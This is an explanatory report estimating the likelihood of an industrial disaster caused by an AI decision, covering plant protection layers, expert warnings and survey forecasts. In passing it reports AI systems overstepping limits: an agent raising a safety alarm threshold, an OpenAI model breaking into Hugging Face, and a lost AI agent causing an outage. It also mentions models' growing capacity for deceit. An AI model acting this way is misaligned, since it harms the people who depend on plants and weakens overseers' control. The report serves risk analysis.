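# How likely is a serious industrial disaster caused by an AI decision? Expert judgements and their evidence

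## What an industrial disaster caused by an AI decision would be

An industrial AI disaster is a single event with mass casualties, major destruction or the loss of an essential service that would not have happened without the output of an AI system in an industrial system. A refinery explosion could qualify, as could a blackout that leaves a region without power for days. Some specialists expect such an event sooner or later, and a few call it nearly inevitable. Whether that is reasonable depends largely on plant engineering, because plants usually have a lot of other equipment that can keep a computer's wrong output from bursting a vessel.

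### How a plant stays under control

Refineries, power grids and waterworks are cyber-physical systems, which link sensors, computers and machinery so that software acts on the physical world. Engineers call the hardware and software that monitor and control the equipment operational technology, to distinguish it from office computing. Its basic unit is the control loop, described in the *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) from NIST, the US standards institute. A sensor measures something, such as temperature, and sends the reading to a controller. The controller compares the reading with a set point, the value the process should have, and computes a command. An actuator, such as a valve, breaker or motor, carries out the command. The cycle repeats every few milliseconds in some processes and every few minutes in others. Human operators watch on screens and can change the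 set points or take over by hand.

In closed-loop control, the controller's output changes the process without a person approving each action. A household thermostat works this way.

Suppose a company makes resin in a steel reactor. The reaction gives off heat, which is carried away by cold water running through a jacket around the vessel. The contents should stay at 150 °C. The sensor is a temperature probe and the actuator is the cooling-water valve. The controller between them is a machine-learning model that the company trained on years of plant data to hold the temperature steady with as little water as possible.

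A sensible owner backs up the controller with protection layers, which are barriers meant to stop a fault from becoming an accident. *Essentials of Safety Instrumented Systems*, a guide from ABB, which makes such systems, lists the layers in order. The design of the process comes first, then the ordinary control system and the operator who responds to its alarms. If they fail, a safety instrumented system shuts the process down. If the pressure still climbs, a relief valve or a rupture disc (a plate that bursts at a chosen pressure) releases it. A dike catches what spills, and emergency crews respond to whatever the other layers fail to contain.

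A safety instrumented system automatically brings a process to a safe state when a measurement passes a preset limit. It is a separate system, typically with its own sensors, logic and valves. According to NIST, builders historically kept it physically apart from the control system, though some newer designs let the two exchange data or combine them in one device. An alarm gives weaker protection because it works only if a person notices it, understands it and acts in time. *Using Alarms As An Independent Layer of Protection*, a paper for process engineers, contrasts alarms with relief valves and automatic trips on this point.

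Several layers of protection are much safer than one, but only if they fail independently. A common-cause failure is one fault that disables several layers, or several plants, at once. The engineering consultancy E2G warns in *Engineering 101* that if the controller and the safety system share a sensor, its failure can disable both. To prevent this, Britain's safety regulator, HSE, recommends in *Control systems* mixing technologies and keeping equipment physically apart. For example, a spring-loaded relief valve opens at a set pressure regardless of what the software computes.

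### Adviser, controller, agent

AI can enter this arrangement in three places, and "a bad decision" means something different in each. (A decision here is just an output that selects or recommends an action. The word implies nothing about understanding.)

Advice to a human operator is the oldest and most familiar use. *Unpacking Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Industries* (Bach, Kristiansen and colleagues, 2023) reviewed research on how people work with AI where failures can kill, and found that AI's most common role was supporting human decisions. In the resin plant, a screen would recommend a fifth less cooling water and the operator would click "accept". The bad decision is a recommendation that is wrong for the actual state of the plant, or a warning that never appears. Either one causes harm only through what the operator does or fails to do. But the operator may not catch the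 error, since Bach and colleagues also describe automation bias, the habit of favouring a machine's suggestion over other information even when the suggestion is wrong.

A trained model in closed-loop control acts without an operator's approval, so a bad decision is a command that moves the process towards danger. A command that fits the model's input data can still be bad if the data are wrong or if the plant has changed since training (which engineers call drift). *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), written by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and eight partner agencies, urges caution with AI that directly influences control because trouble can escalate before operators notice. For local controllers, it lists only modest uses, in which small pre-trained models detect anomalies, balance loads or hold a known safe state.

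The decision could also come from an agent, a program that takes in data, chooses steps and carries them out on its own, often with a large language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots) at its core. An agent with the right access can change settings or rewrite control code. In late 2025 CISA said language models were mostly used in business networks, on data exported from the plant, but told owners to expect devices with built-in AI for engineering and for modifying control. An agent's bad decision would be a change that makes the plant less safe, and it may come months before anything goes wrong. For example, the resin company might ask an agent to reduce nuisance alarms, and the agent might raise the high-temperature alarm from 165 to 185 °C, with no immediate effect.

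The usual safety argument, that protection layers can catch a bad controller's errors, is harder to apply to agents because an agent can weaken the layers themselves. One long-standing defence, which NIST recommends, is to leave the key switches on controllers and safety systems in the "Run" position except while someone is programming them. CISA goes further on language models, saying they "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology.

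### From a wrong reading to an explosion

Back to the resin reactor, with the trained model in closed-loop control. One way to lose the vessel runs as follows.

1. Residue coats the temperature probe, which now shows 140 °C when the contents are at 150. A second probe of a different make would expose the disagreement, if anything in the plant compares the two.
2. The model responds to the low reading and closes the cooling valve most of the way. A mechanical stop that guarantees a minimum flow of water would end the story here. So might a rule that returns the loop to conventional control when the model's output leaves a permitted range, a kind of fallback CISA recommends.
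3. The contents warm up. Heat production rises steeply with temperature, while heat removal rises only in proportion to the gap between the contents and the cooling water, and there is now little water. Each degree makes the next come faster. An alarm could still bring the operator to open the valve by hand, provided it takes its signal from something other than the coated probe.
4. The true temperature passes the limit of the safety instrumented system, which ought to stop the feed and flood the jacket. With its own probe it does so, and the company loses a batch of resin. If it shares the coated one, it sees no emergency.
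5. Gas from the overheated mixture drives up the pressure until the relief valve opens. That saves the vessel if the designers sized the valve for a runaway reaction and not just for a milder upset.
6. The vessel bursts. Distance, blast walls and an early evacuation can now reduce the number of deaths, and nothing else can.

If the probe had been clean and the model had discounted a correct reading, perhaps because its training data contained no runaway, even a safety system that shared the probe would have tripped at step 4. In this plant at least, a false measurement is more dangerous than a poor model because more than one layer may depend on the measurement.

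The later steps have already happened at plants without any AI. In December 2007 a reactor at T2 Laboratories in Florida exploded, and the US Chemical Safety Board concluded that an inadequate cooling system had probably let the reaction run away (CSB, 2009). The reactor burst about ten minutes after the first report of a cooling problem (EHS Today, a trade magazine), so operators had little time to diagnose the fault.

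A later investigation, CSB's *Fatal Runaway Reaction and Explosion at Givaudan Sense Colour / D.D. Williamson* (2026), describes layers of protection failing one after another. In November 2024 a vent valve on a reactor at a caramel-colouring plant in Louisville, Kentucky, failed in the closed position. Heat and pressure built up, and the sugar ingredient began to decompose faster than the cooling water could handle. The plant had no alarms to warn operators that they had passed the safe operating limits. Its written procedures called for evacuation at that point, but the company had trained staff poorly on those limits, and they stayed to troubleshoot. The emergency relief system opened as designed at 75 pounds per square inch, but the pressure still rose to 237. According to CSB, the relief system needed to be four times larger. The blast brought down a control room 40 feet away, killed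 two people and seriously injured three.

A stuck valve started the Louisville accident, as the model does in the resin plant. This ordinary fault led to a fatal explosion because management did not know how the sugar could react, and the relief system was therefore undersized. An AI controller in a plant like that would be one more possible source of the first fault, and how serious the fault became would depend on the plant's other weaknesses.

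### Four tests and some hard cases

An event counts as an industrial AI disaster if it happened in an industrial setting, caused large harm that nobody intended, and would not have happened without an AI's output.

A necessary cause is one without which the disaster would not have happened. A disaster can have several, and in the resin plant the coated probe and the shared sensor are necessary causes too. The explosion passes the test because the model's command caused it. But a conventional controller connected to the same coated probe would also have closed the valve, so replacing the model with older technology would not have prevented the explosion. The test can therefore attribute accidents to AI, but counting those accidents does not measure how much danger AI has added.

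"Industrial" covers plants, grids, pipelines, waterworks and similar systems that run on operational technology. It excludes a mistaken diagnosis in a hospital or a self-driving car crash. Bach and colleagues use a broader category, "safety-critical industries", which includes healthcare and aviation.

Official usage is looser about cause and intention. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), a paper for the OECD, the intergovernmental economic organisation, defines an AI incident as any event in which AI "directly or indirectly leads to" harm, including through intentional misuse. A single death makes an incident "serious", but the paper reserves "disaster" for one that disrupts the life of a community or a society and may strain or overwhelm its capacity to cope. If an AI model had closed the valve in Louisville, the explosion would clearly be a serious incident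 by these definitions. It would probably not be a disaster, although it did an estimated $40 million in damage and threw a 2,000-pound piece of the reactor into someone's yard.

If a hacker uses AI to break into a plant and blow it up, the event does not count as an industrial disaster caused by an AI decision, because a person intended the harm. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) draws a similar line between misuse, in which a person sets out to do damage and the AI may work exactly as designed, and cases where the AI system itself produces the harm despite good intentions. Attacks still matter, but the definition excludes them because they depend on attackers' motives and skill, which can't be predicted from a plant's engineering. Combining them with accidents would make any single probability hard to interpret.

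A disaster can count as caused by an AI decision even when a human operator acted on the AI's advice. If an AI system recommends less cooling, the operator agrees and the reactor explodes, the explosion counts as long as the operator would not have reduced cooling without the recommendation. This is true even though the operator also made an error. Investigators may struggle to establish what the operator would otherwise have done, and an owner may find it convenient to blame the operator. A count of such accidents could therefore easily be too low.

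An accident that starts with an engineer typing a wrong setting can still count as caused by an AI decision. Gartner (2026), a business research firm, centres its warning on this kind of error. Its analyst Wam Voster says the next great infrastructure failure may come from "a well-intentioned engineer, a flawed update script, or a misplaced decimal". If the engineer misplaces a decimal in the AI model's configuration and the model's commands then wreck the plant, the accident meets the definition because the typing error and the AI's output were both necessary. Many people would fairly call this human error, but it still counts. If the misplaced decimal goes straight into a conventional controller, the accident doesn't count because no AI took part.

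How many accidents count as AI disasters depends on whether ordinary software counts as AI. CISA uses a definition from US law under which AI is, roughly, any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards human-defined objectives. It therefore classes ladder logic (the if-then rules engineers have long written for industrial controllers) and some safety instrumented systems as AI without machine learning. Taken literally, this definition would make many old control-system failures AI accidents, and forecasting the first AI disaster would make little sense. But CISA limits its guidance to machine learning, language models and agents. This report draws the same line and counts software as AI only if it learned its behaviour from data, so an accident involving only hand-written rules does not qualify.

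### What a probability has to specify

Perset and Aranda define risk as a function of the probability of an event and the severity of its consequences. Their example is an explosion at a chemical plant, which matters more if many people live nearby. A probability estimate is meaningful only if it specifies the event, the minimum severity, the place and the deadline.

The probability of an industrial AI disaster depends on the deadline more than people tend to notice. If, for illustration, the chance of one somewhere in the world stayed at 2 percent a year, the chance of at least one within *n* years would be 1 − 0.98ⁿ, or about 10 percent over five years and about 64 percent over fifty. With no deadline, it would approach certainty, as it would more slowly at a tenth of that yearly rate. "Sooner or later" and "nearly inevitable" are therefore compatible with a small yearly risk, and an expert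 who uses those words does not necessarily disagree with an engineer who calls the risk low.

The likelihood also depends on which sites are counted, since a chance that is tiny for one reactor may be considerable for all the reactors in the world. It depends on the severity threshold too, which surveys usually set in deaths or dollars. A low threshold includes accidents the size of the one in Louisville that a high threshold would exclude.

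Gartner predicts that by 2028 misconfigured AI in cyber-physical systems will shut down national critical infrastructure in a G20 country. It gives no probability, so readers cannot tell whether it considers the event nearly certain or merely more likely than not. It also does not specify how much infrastructure must stop, or for how long. A ten-minute outage in one city could therefore count as a shutdown, although it would not be a disaster in the way that a week without power across a whole country would be.

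## Public warnings by named experts

Gartner's forecast is vague, but it is more specific than most public warnings about an AI disaster because it gives a year. Several of the other warnings concern pandemics or cyberattacks rather than accidents in plants and grids. Press coverage also tends to merge the claim that a serious AI disaster could happen with the much stronger claim that one almost certainly will, and with the claim that governments won't regulate AI properly until one does. The last claim is about governments and could be true even if no disaster ever happens.

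### Gartner's blackout

Gartner's forecast, published on 12 February 2026, uses a blackout as its example. A power grid has to match generation to consumption at every moment. If the two diverge, operators may isolate part of the grid or shed load, which means cutting off some customers to protect the rest of the network. In Gartner's scenario, a misconfigured predictive model misclassifies demand as instability and triggers these measures across whole regions or even countries when nothing is wrong.

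The resin reactor differs from a power grid because a reactor is usually safe once it has shut down, so a layer that stops the process protects people. On a grid, the shutdown itself is the harm, and an automatic trip doesn't help if the model has in effect caused the trip. A cap on how much load the model may disconnect without an operator's consent would help, as would a quick way to reconnect that load. However, a needless disconnection may leave the equipment undamaged, in which case power could return within hours.

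Gartner argues mostly from the opacity of AI models. Its analyst Wam Voster compares modern models to "black boxes" and points out that even their developers cannot always predict the effect of a small configuration change. This is a fair reason to think such a blackout is possible, but only weak evidence that one will happen by 2028. That depends on how many grids let a model cut off customers, how often somebody misconfigures such a model, and how often an operator catches the mistake in time. Gartner's press release gives none of these figures and doesn't explain how the firm chose the date, though it refers clients to a separate report. When Gartner (2021) publicised earlier predictions about critical infrastructure, it did at least mention a survey and describe the respondents.

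The release uses "will" without qualification. The next day, the trade journalist Tarre (2026) changed this to "could" in *Gartner warns misconfigured AI could halt G20 power*, so readers of the two versions might understand the forecast very differently. Gartner's advice fits the softer version better. It advises owners to install an override that only authorised operators can use, to test changes on a digital twin (a full simulated copy of the system), and to monitor the AI so that they can quickly undo a bad change. The forecast would probably fail if every owner did this, so Gartner seems to expect that at least one won't.

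Gartner also has a commercial interest in making the danger seem urgent, because the release advertises the client report and a series of security conferences. This doesn't make the forecast wrong, but without a published method, readers have little basis for judging it except Gartner's reputation.

### The consultants who expect it sooner

Two days after Gartner's release, Network World's *AI will likely shut down critical infrastructure on its own* (2026), which first ran on CIO.com, gathered reactions from five people in security and technology, most of them consultants or analysts. According to its standfirst, consultants think the shutdown will probably come "much sooner" than 2028. None of the five gives a date in the article.

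Matt Morris, founder of Ghostline Strategies, is concerned about drift. If the readings from a pressure valve change slowly, a model may treat the change as background noise where an experienced manager would suspect a serious fault. Sanchit Vir Gogia, chief analyst at Greyhound Research, gives similar examples, such as a smoothing algorithm that filters out weak signals, or a small change of threshold that makes a model worse at spotting anomalies. He thinks such problems start subtly and then cascade.

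The danger depends on what else monitors the process, as it did with the coated probe in the resin reactor. Gogia argues that once a model influences a physical process, even indirectly, it is part of the control system and "inherits the responsibilities of safety engineering". Owners should therefore be required to work out the worst that each AI component could do, and what would stop a runaway if the component's thresholds were wrong.

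Flavio Villanustre, head of information security at LexisNexis Risk Solutions, is more worried that boards and chief executives, attracted by lower costs, won't slow down until after their own company has had a catastrophe. Brian Levine, a cybersecurity consultant who runs FormerGov, compares putting autonomous agents on top of decades of brittle automation to building "a Jenga tower in a hurricane". According to the article, he agrees that the risks are "extremely likely", but that is the reporter's summary, and he isn't quoted giving an estimate.

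The strongest phrase in the article, "near inevitability", is also the reporter's. It describes the worries of Bob Wilson, a cybersecurity adviser at Info-Tech Research Group, but Wilson calls the plausibility of a disaster from a bad AI decision "quite strong". That is a weaker claim, because an event can be plausible and still unlikely, like a fire in a given house. Wilson's evidence is that companies are deploying AI quickly and governing it poorly. He treats these as leading indicators, measurements that change before accidents do and so can warn of them, and concludes that they justify spending on governance and controls. He would manage an AI system like an employee who might do damage by accident, with strict rules on who can change its settings. This advice is sensible even if the chance of a disaster is small.

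Consultants who advise companies on such problems benefit when companies worry about those problems. They also see inside more companies than most people do, so their shared impression that deployment is moving too fast deserves some weight, although it isn't an estimate of when a disaster might happen or how likely one is.

### Wooldridge and the Hindenburg

Michael Wooldridge is a professor of computer science at Oxford. The Royal Academy of Engineering describes him as a founder of the field of multi-agent systems, which studies how AI systems interact. In February 2026 he told The Guardian that a Hindenburg moment was "a real risk for AI". Tangermann later quoted the remark in *AI CEOs Worried About Chernobyl-Style Event*, an article for the news site Futurism. The Hindenburg was a German airship that burned in 1937. Wooldridge argues that the fire, which killed 36 people, ended the world's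 interest in airships. He is therefore talking about a disaster shocking enough to turn the public against AI, which needn't be a very large one.

*Oxford professor's AI disaster warning* (2026), from New Zealand's public broadcaster RNZ, reports two of the professor's examples: a lethal software update for self-driving cars and an AI-driven breach of airline systems. The software update would not count as an industrial AI disaster, and neither would the breach, at least if someone carried it out on purpose.

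He blames the commercial rush to get products to market, and the tendency of AI that learns from probabilities to swing from very accurate answers to complete fabrications. He had made a similar point in a Royal Society lecture that February. Hertford College's *Professor Michael Wooldridge delivers Faraday Prize Lecture at Royal Society* (2026) reports that he described systems such as ChatGPT as failing in surprising and unpredictable ways, but stressed that the talk was not a critique of AI. Only part of this applies to industry. A small model that adjusts a cooling valve doesn't compose answers, so it can't fabricate them as a chatbot can. Commercial pressure, however, affects plant owners as well as AI companies.

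Wooldridge does not say when a disaster would happen. RNZ reports him as predicting that one of these disasters "is going to happen", which is much stronger than "a real risk". He may well have been that definite on air, but the words are RNZ's. As an academic, he has less obvious reason than a consultant to exaggerate the danger.

### Russell and Chernobyl

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, has studied AI for more than 40 years and wrote one of its standard textbooks. He has several times quoted a warning about a Chernobyl-scale disaster from an AI company's chief executive, whom he did not name. Many news reports credit the warning to Russell himself.

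In the interview *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks* (2025), Russell recalled the executive telling him that the companies were in an arms race and that only governments could stop it. The executive didn't expect them to do so "unless there's a Chernobyl-scale disaster". Russell repeated the story in an interview at an Indian summit, NDTV's *"Chernobyl-Scale Disaster" Warning In AI Guru Stuart Russell's Note To World*, and added that the executive considered such a disaster the best case. Russell explained the alternative in a podcast quoted in Gardels's *AI Has Entered The 'Loss Of Control' Transition*. If governments never step in, the executive expects a much bigger and perhaps irreversible catastrophe later.

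The executive said governments would not regulate effectively unless a disaster happened, but he gave no probability of one. Chernobyl was an accident at a power station, but the story uses it only to indicate scale. Russell himself describes cyberattacks, a coordinated trading attack that causes a global recession, and, at the extreme, human extinction. He was also referring to extinction when he told AFP that governments were letting companies "play Russian roulette with every human being on earth", as Bove (2026) reported in *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race*. He doesn't discuss a controller closing the wrong valve, and he sets no date.

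Later accounts left out much of this. NDTV opens its report by attributing to Russell the view that only a Chernobyl-like disaster could jolt world leaders into action. Madhyamam's headline, *AI guru Stuart Russell warns of a Chernobyl-scale AI disaster without regulation*, goes further and says he is warning of the disaster itself. Even Gardels, who quotes the executive's words in full, ends by hoping that Russell is wrong "that only a disaster can save us".

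Russell may share some of the executive's pessimism, but he keeps arguing for regulation before a disaster happens. In the NDTV interview he asked governments to set an acceptable level of risk for each type of consequence. AI Brief's *Stuart Russell warns AI regulation may wait for disaster* (2026) summarises a Guardian column in which he called for licences and minimum safety standards before companies build and release the most advanced systems. He presumably thinks such rules are possible without a disaster, since he would otherwise have little reason to ask for them.

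Taken literally, the executive's claim is probably too strong. Bove notes that China and the EU have taken a harder line on AI than the United States or India, and they did so without an AI Chernobyl. The executive could reply that these rules haven't stopped the race, which was his test of effective regulation. But political pressure can also grow after smaller incidents. In July 2026 an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and Gardels treats this as the moment a theoretical worry became real. By September, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), AI executives and researchers were urging governments, rivals and outside institutions to restrain the whole field.

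### The executives' fears, and the people who sound certain

In March 2026 The Economist reported that AI bosses feared a Chernobyl-style event that would make their technology toxic to the public. Tangermann's Futurism article about this report has the subheading "It's only a matter of time, they fear", and he writes that the crisis is no longer a question of "if, but when". Both phrases are Futurism's wording, not quotes from executives. The only executive the article quotes is Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic. He wrote that it was "deeply unclear" whether society was mature enough for the power it was about to receive, which is a serious worry but not a prediction that a disaster will happen.

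The Economist was more careful in the notes to its podcast *AI catastrophe could be around the corner*, where it asks whether a catastrophe is imminent but doesn't answer. It is concerned because developers appear to put speed before safety, AI could help people who want to cause destruction, and models are becoming more capable of deceit. It doesn't mention plant accidents.

Industrial disasters don't seem to be what worries AI executives most either. For Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), reporters privately asked almost every AI leader they met which risk worried them most. Nearly all named a killer pathogen that somebody creates with AI's help, which Axios describes as plausible but not likely. Creating one would also be a deliberate act, so even if the executives' fear is justified, it is very poor evidence about whether an AI decision will cause a disaster at a refinery or in a power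 grid.

Some critics don't take the fear at face value. The New Republic's *The AI Giants’ Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch* argues, as its title suggests, that the warnings help sell AI. The logic is understandable, since a product that could end civilisation must be powerful. AlgorithmWatch's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* accuses executives of using distant threats to draw attention away from present harm, and observes that the nuclear industry, by contrast, always played its dangers down. But an AI disaster comparable to Chernobyl would be terrible for AI companies, so their executives also have good reason to fear one. Their motives therefore do little to settle whether the warnings are sincere.

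Michael Hayden, a former director of the CIA, comes closest to certainty in his own words. He was among seven former officials and security experts interviewed for Axios' *The Big One*. He was talking about a cyberattack on an unprecedented scale, with Russia as a possible culprit, when he said, "I think it's going to happen, that's assured," perhaps in one year and perhaps in five. His statement is therefore not evidence that an industrial accident is inevitable.

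Another of the seven, Paul Nakasone, a former head of the US National Security Agency, described a scenario much closer to an industrial AI disaster. In it, a state that has already broken into another country's food or water systems loses control of an AI agent there and accidentally causes an outage. This would arguably count as an industrial AI disaster because the outage would be unintended, even though the break-in was deliberate. Nakasone did not estimate how likely this was.

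Others in the group expect something less dramatic. Kevin Mandia, founder of the security firm Mandiant, thinks a major attack would hit a few targets or a single industry, because it would make no sense for attackers to use their best weapons on everything at once. Jen Easterly, former head of CISA, says AI is making existing weaknesses worse, including brittle systems and automation that people trust too much. In Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity*, she predicts "a quiet evolution of familiar tactics". If she is right, familiar defences should keep much of their value.

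### Engineers and operators who expect to manage the risk

Robert M. Lee runs Dragos, a company that protects operational technology from cyberattack, and he works more closely with industrial systems than anyone quoted so far. In Dragos' *Preparing Critical Infrastructure for the AI Revolution* (2026), he reports that companies are starting to move AI from supporting roles into the control loop. He says companies are seriously discussing letting AI agents make decisions in mines and in battery, solar and wind farms, and that there are a few early deployments. He thinks companies would adopt these products less eagerly if they weren't called "AI", and that adoption will outpace risk management unless people act now.

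Lee wants companies to prepare for two kinds of failure. A plant might come to depend on an AI supplier that disappears overnight, or AI might make operations so complicated that nobody can work out the cause of an accident. That would make it hard to prevent another one or to establish whether AI was to blame. He calls a market correction "near inevitable", but he is fairly optimistic about safety: "We've never been better positioned to address this challenge." The people, technology and knowledge needed to secure industrial systems, he says, already exist. He would test AI as rigorously as engineers have always tested control systems, monitor the plant's networks, and make sure the plant can still run without AI. Dragos sells the monitoring, which gives him a reason to call the problem both serious and solvable.

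T&D World's *Utility Leaders Say Trust, Integration and Human Oversight Will Determine AI Adoption* reports on a 2026 panel with leaders from three American utilities, Dominion Energy, Duquesne Light and Southern Company. The leaders described a cautious approach to AI in critical grid operations, based on transparency, repeatable results and human oversight.

In *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management*, Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan, two officials at California's grid operator, describe a pilot in which a large language model helps to manage requests for planned maintenance. Gartner's scenario requires a model with enough control to black out a region, and this one has far less. Gartner maintains that modern power networks already rely on AI for real-time balancing, and one pilot can't refute that, since grids may use other kinds of model elsewhere. But the pilot does suggest that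 operators are cautious about giving AI control of equipment that could cause a blackout.

Advice from an AI can also cause outages. OATI, the software company working with California on the pilot, concedes in *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* that "a single wrong recommendation can cascade into an outage". OATI sells AI to control rooms, so it has no obvious reason to exaggerate this risk.

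Lee and the utility leaders think careful operators can manage the risk. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue more generally that society can control AI much as it has controlled earlier technologies. These views are compatible with predictions of a disaster somewhere, since one company among thousands may still neglect its precautions. Gartner and Lee recommend some of the same measures and differ mainly in how far they trust companies to adopt them.

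It is hard to find a named engineer or grid operator who says publicly that an industrial AI disaster is unlikely. Perhaps few believe it, but people seldom announce that they expect no disaster, and a utility that promised there would be no accident would lose credibility if one happened. Journalists also have little interest in experts who aren't worried. Public warnings therefore overrepresent worried experts, and a survey that asks the same question of many experts, including those who would never have volunteered a view, is a better guide to what experts think.

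## Surveys and forecasts with numbers

In early summer 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies how well people predict events, asked a large panel how likely AI is to cause a disaster by mid-century. The median AI expert answered 62 percent. In October 2025, the forecast on the website Metaculus for a similar event by the end of 2031 was 80 percent. The two figures can't be compared directly because the events differ in size and deadline, and neither event is quite an industrial AI disaster.

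### The LEAP panel

The institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) surveys the same people repeatedly. Its experts include AI scientists, industry leaders and policy researchers. At its launch, the panel also had 60 superforecasters (people with a documented record of unusually accurate forecasts) and about 1,400 members of the public. Most of the public group had been keen participants in earlier research, and the institute weighted the group's answers to represent the US population.

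The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) covers the ninth wave of questions, which the panel answered between 19 May and 10 June. One question asked for the probability that an AI-driven event would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The median expert said 62 percent, the median superforecaster 70 percent, and the public 35 percent. Experts and superforecasters both estimated that, if such an event happens at all, there is a 25 percent chance it will come by 2031 and a 50 percent chance it will come by 2035.

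The causes panellists most often expected were cyberattacks and errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. Autonomous or AI-assisted military systems came next, ahead of transport accidents and people deliberately using AI as a weapon. Nearly all the AI leaders who spoke privately to Axios named an engineered pathogen as their greatest worry. The two groups don't necessarily disagree, because the LEAP question has a low threshold of fifty deaths. An ordinary industrial failure could kill that many people, whereas people who name their worst fear tend to think of something much bigger.

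The 62 percent covers all these causes together, so the chance of a disaster from infrastructure errors alone must be lower. If these errors made up a third of the total, a share chosen only for illustration, that chance would be about 21 percent by 2050.

In another respect the question is too narrow. Few disasters have cost $100 billion, so an event will probably qualify by its death toll. A needless blackout that left a region without power for a week might kill 20 people and cost $10 billion. That would be an industrial AI disaster, since people would have lost an essential service, but it wouldn't qualify under LEAP's question.

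The same experts gave far lower odds to an AI-related global catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The median expert put the chance of one by 2050 at 1 percent if AI progresses slowly and 5 percent if it progresses rapidly. In their written reasons, optimists and pessimists agreed that fast progress is more dangerous because it leaves society less time to adapt. Some expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules before anything so large could happen.

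They also gave a 50 percent chance that the United States, Britain or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. They gave a much lower chance of an AI-driven disaster by about the same date, so many of them must think that governments can take at least this limited step without one.

### From 2050 to nearer dates

The chance of a disaster by a given year can be estimated by multiplying the chance that one ever happens by the chance that, if one happens, it comes by that year. For the experts, this gives 31 percent by 2035 (0.62 × 0.50) and about 16 percent by 2031 (0.62 × 0.25). For the superforecasters, it gives 35 percent and about 18 percent. These figures are approximate because the product of two medians needn't equal the median of the answers people would have given directly. For instance, the panellists who think a disaster most likely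 may also expect it soonest.

Another way to compare forecasts with different deadlines is to find the constant yearly probability that would produce each total. The middle of 2026 to the end of 2050 is 24.5 years, so for a total of 62 percent the yearly probability *r* must satisfy 1 − (1 − *r*)²⁴·⁵ = 0.62, which gives about 3.9 percent. The same calculation gives 4.8 percent for the superforecasters and 1.7 percent for the public.

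A constant risk of 3.9 percent a year would reach a cumulative 16 percent in late 2030 and 31 percent around the end of 2035, which almost exactly matches the experts' timing. In effect, they expect the yearly risk to stay about level. This is a little surprising, since companies are giving AI more to do in infrastructure every year. The experts may think safeguards will improve at about the same pace, or they may have spread their probability evenly over the years without thinking about rates.

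Either way, "nearly inevitable" overstates the median expert's view. At 3.9 percent a year, the chance of at least one disaster would not reach 90 percent until the 2080s. It would be about 9 percent by the end of 2028, Gartner's deadline. However, Gartner's forecast has no minimum death toll, so it would be easier to fulfil.

The median also hides a lot of disagreement. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) analysed the panel's earlier forecasts in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* and found that differences between experts contributed about as much variation as each expert's own uncertainty. Replacing one panellist with another could therefore change a forecast considerably.

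### The Delphi study

A Delphi study is a survey in several anonymous rounds, in which experts see each other's reasons and may revise their answers. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports one that ran from September to November 2025 with 272 specialists from 37 countries, 214 of whom completed all three rounds. The researchers divided the dangers of AI into 24 risks, from discrimination to weapons. Each expert rated only the risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each risk.

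For each risk, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm. MIT FutureTech, the research group that led the study, asked them "how likely is each of the following levels of harm to occur" over the next five years. They answered once assuming business as usual, with no new safeguards specific to AI, and once assuming that companies and governments take pragmatic, cost-effective measures. The top three levels are the relevant ones for industry.

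| Level | People | Infrastructure | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substantial | 1–99 casualties | Several towns lose services, or hospitals cannot function | $1 million to $100 million |
| Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | Several cities without power | $100 million to $10 billion |
| Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | Several countries without power | More than $100 billion |

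The explosion in Louisville would be "substantial" on this scale, and most of the industrial AI disasters that people warn about would be "severe". In the study's best-known result, experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 percent chance of causing "catastrophic" harm by 2030 under business as usual. They put the chance at 21.5 percent for AI with dangerous capabilities, such as deception or skill at hacking, and 21 percent for AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks.

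The closest match to a controller that closes the wrong valve is "lack of capability or robustness", which covers AI that fails to work reliably under varying conditions. One expert who commented on it thought a catastrophe was possible if fragile AI components supported critical infrastructure without a backup, but considered the risk much lower with stress tests, fail-safe design and human oversight. Those safeguards are more or less the protection layers of the resin plant.

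"Overreliance and unsafe use" is also relevant, because an operator who accepts bad advice from an AI is relying on it too much. But the definition of this risk is mainly about people who become emotionally or materially dependent on AI, so the ratings may be a poor guide to the risk in control rooms. It ranked 20th of the 24 risks by severity, but eighth when all the experts named the three risks that concerned them most.

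With pragmatic measures in place, all 24 risks still had at least a 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, and only five stayed above 10 percent. Poor robustness and overreliance weren't among those five, so the chance for each must fall between 5 and 10 percent with those measures, and be somewhat higher under business as usual. Those are high probabilities for an event on the scale of a million deaths or a power failure across several countries.

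A comparison with LEAP is one reason to doubt it. LEAP's experts gave about a 16 percent chance that an event with any AI-related cause would kill at least 50 people by 2031. The Delphi experts gave a higher chance, by 2030, that a single risk would cause a level of harm whose death threshold is 1 million. Both figures can't be right if the two groups were judging the same kind of event, but they probably weren't. The Delphi scale covers ten kinds of harm, including damage to privacy and democracy, and MIT FutureTech told experts to use the highest level reached by any kind of harm. A worldwide loss of privacy would therefore count as a catastrophe even if nobody died.

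The harm could also be the total from many events. An expert on discrimination, for example, added up losses across recruitment, insurance and loans over a year. By that method, AI could do $100 billion of harm through millions of small errors, without any accident large enough to be called a disaster.

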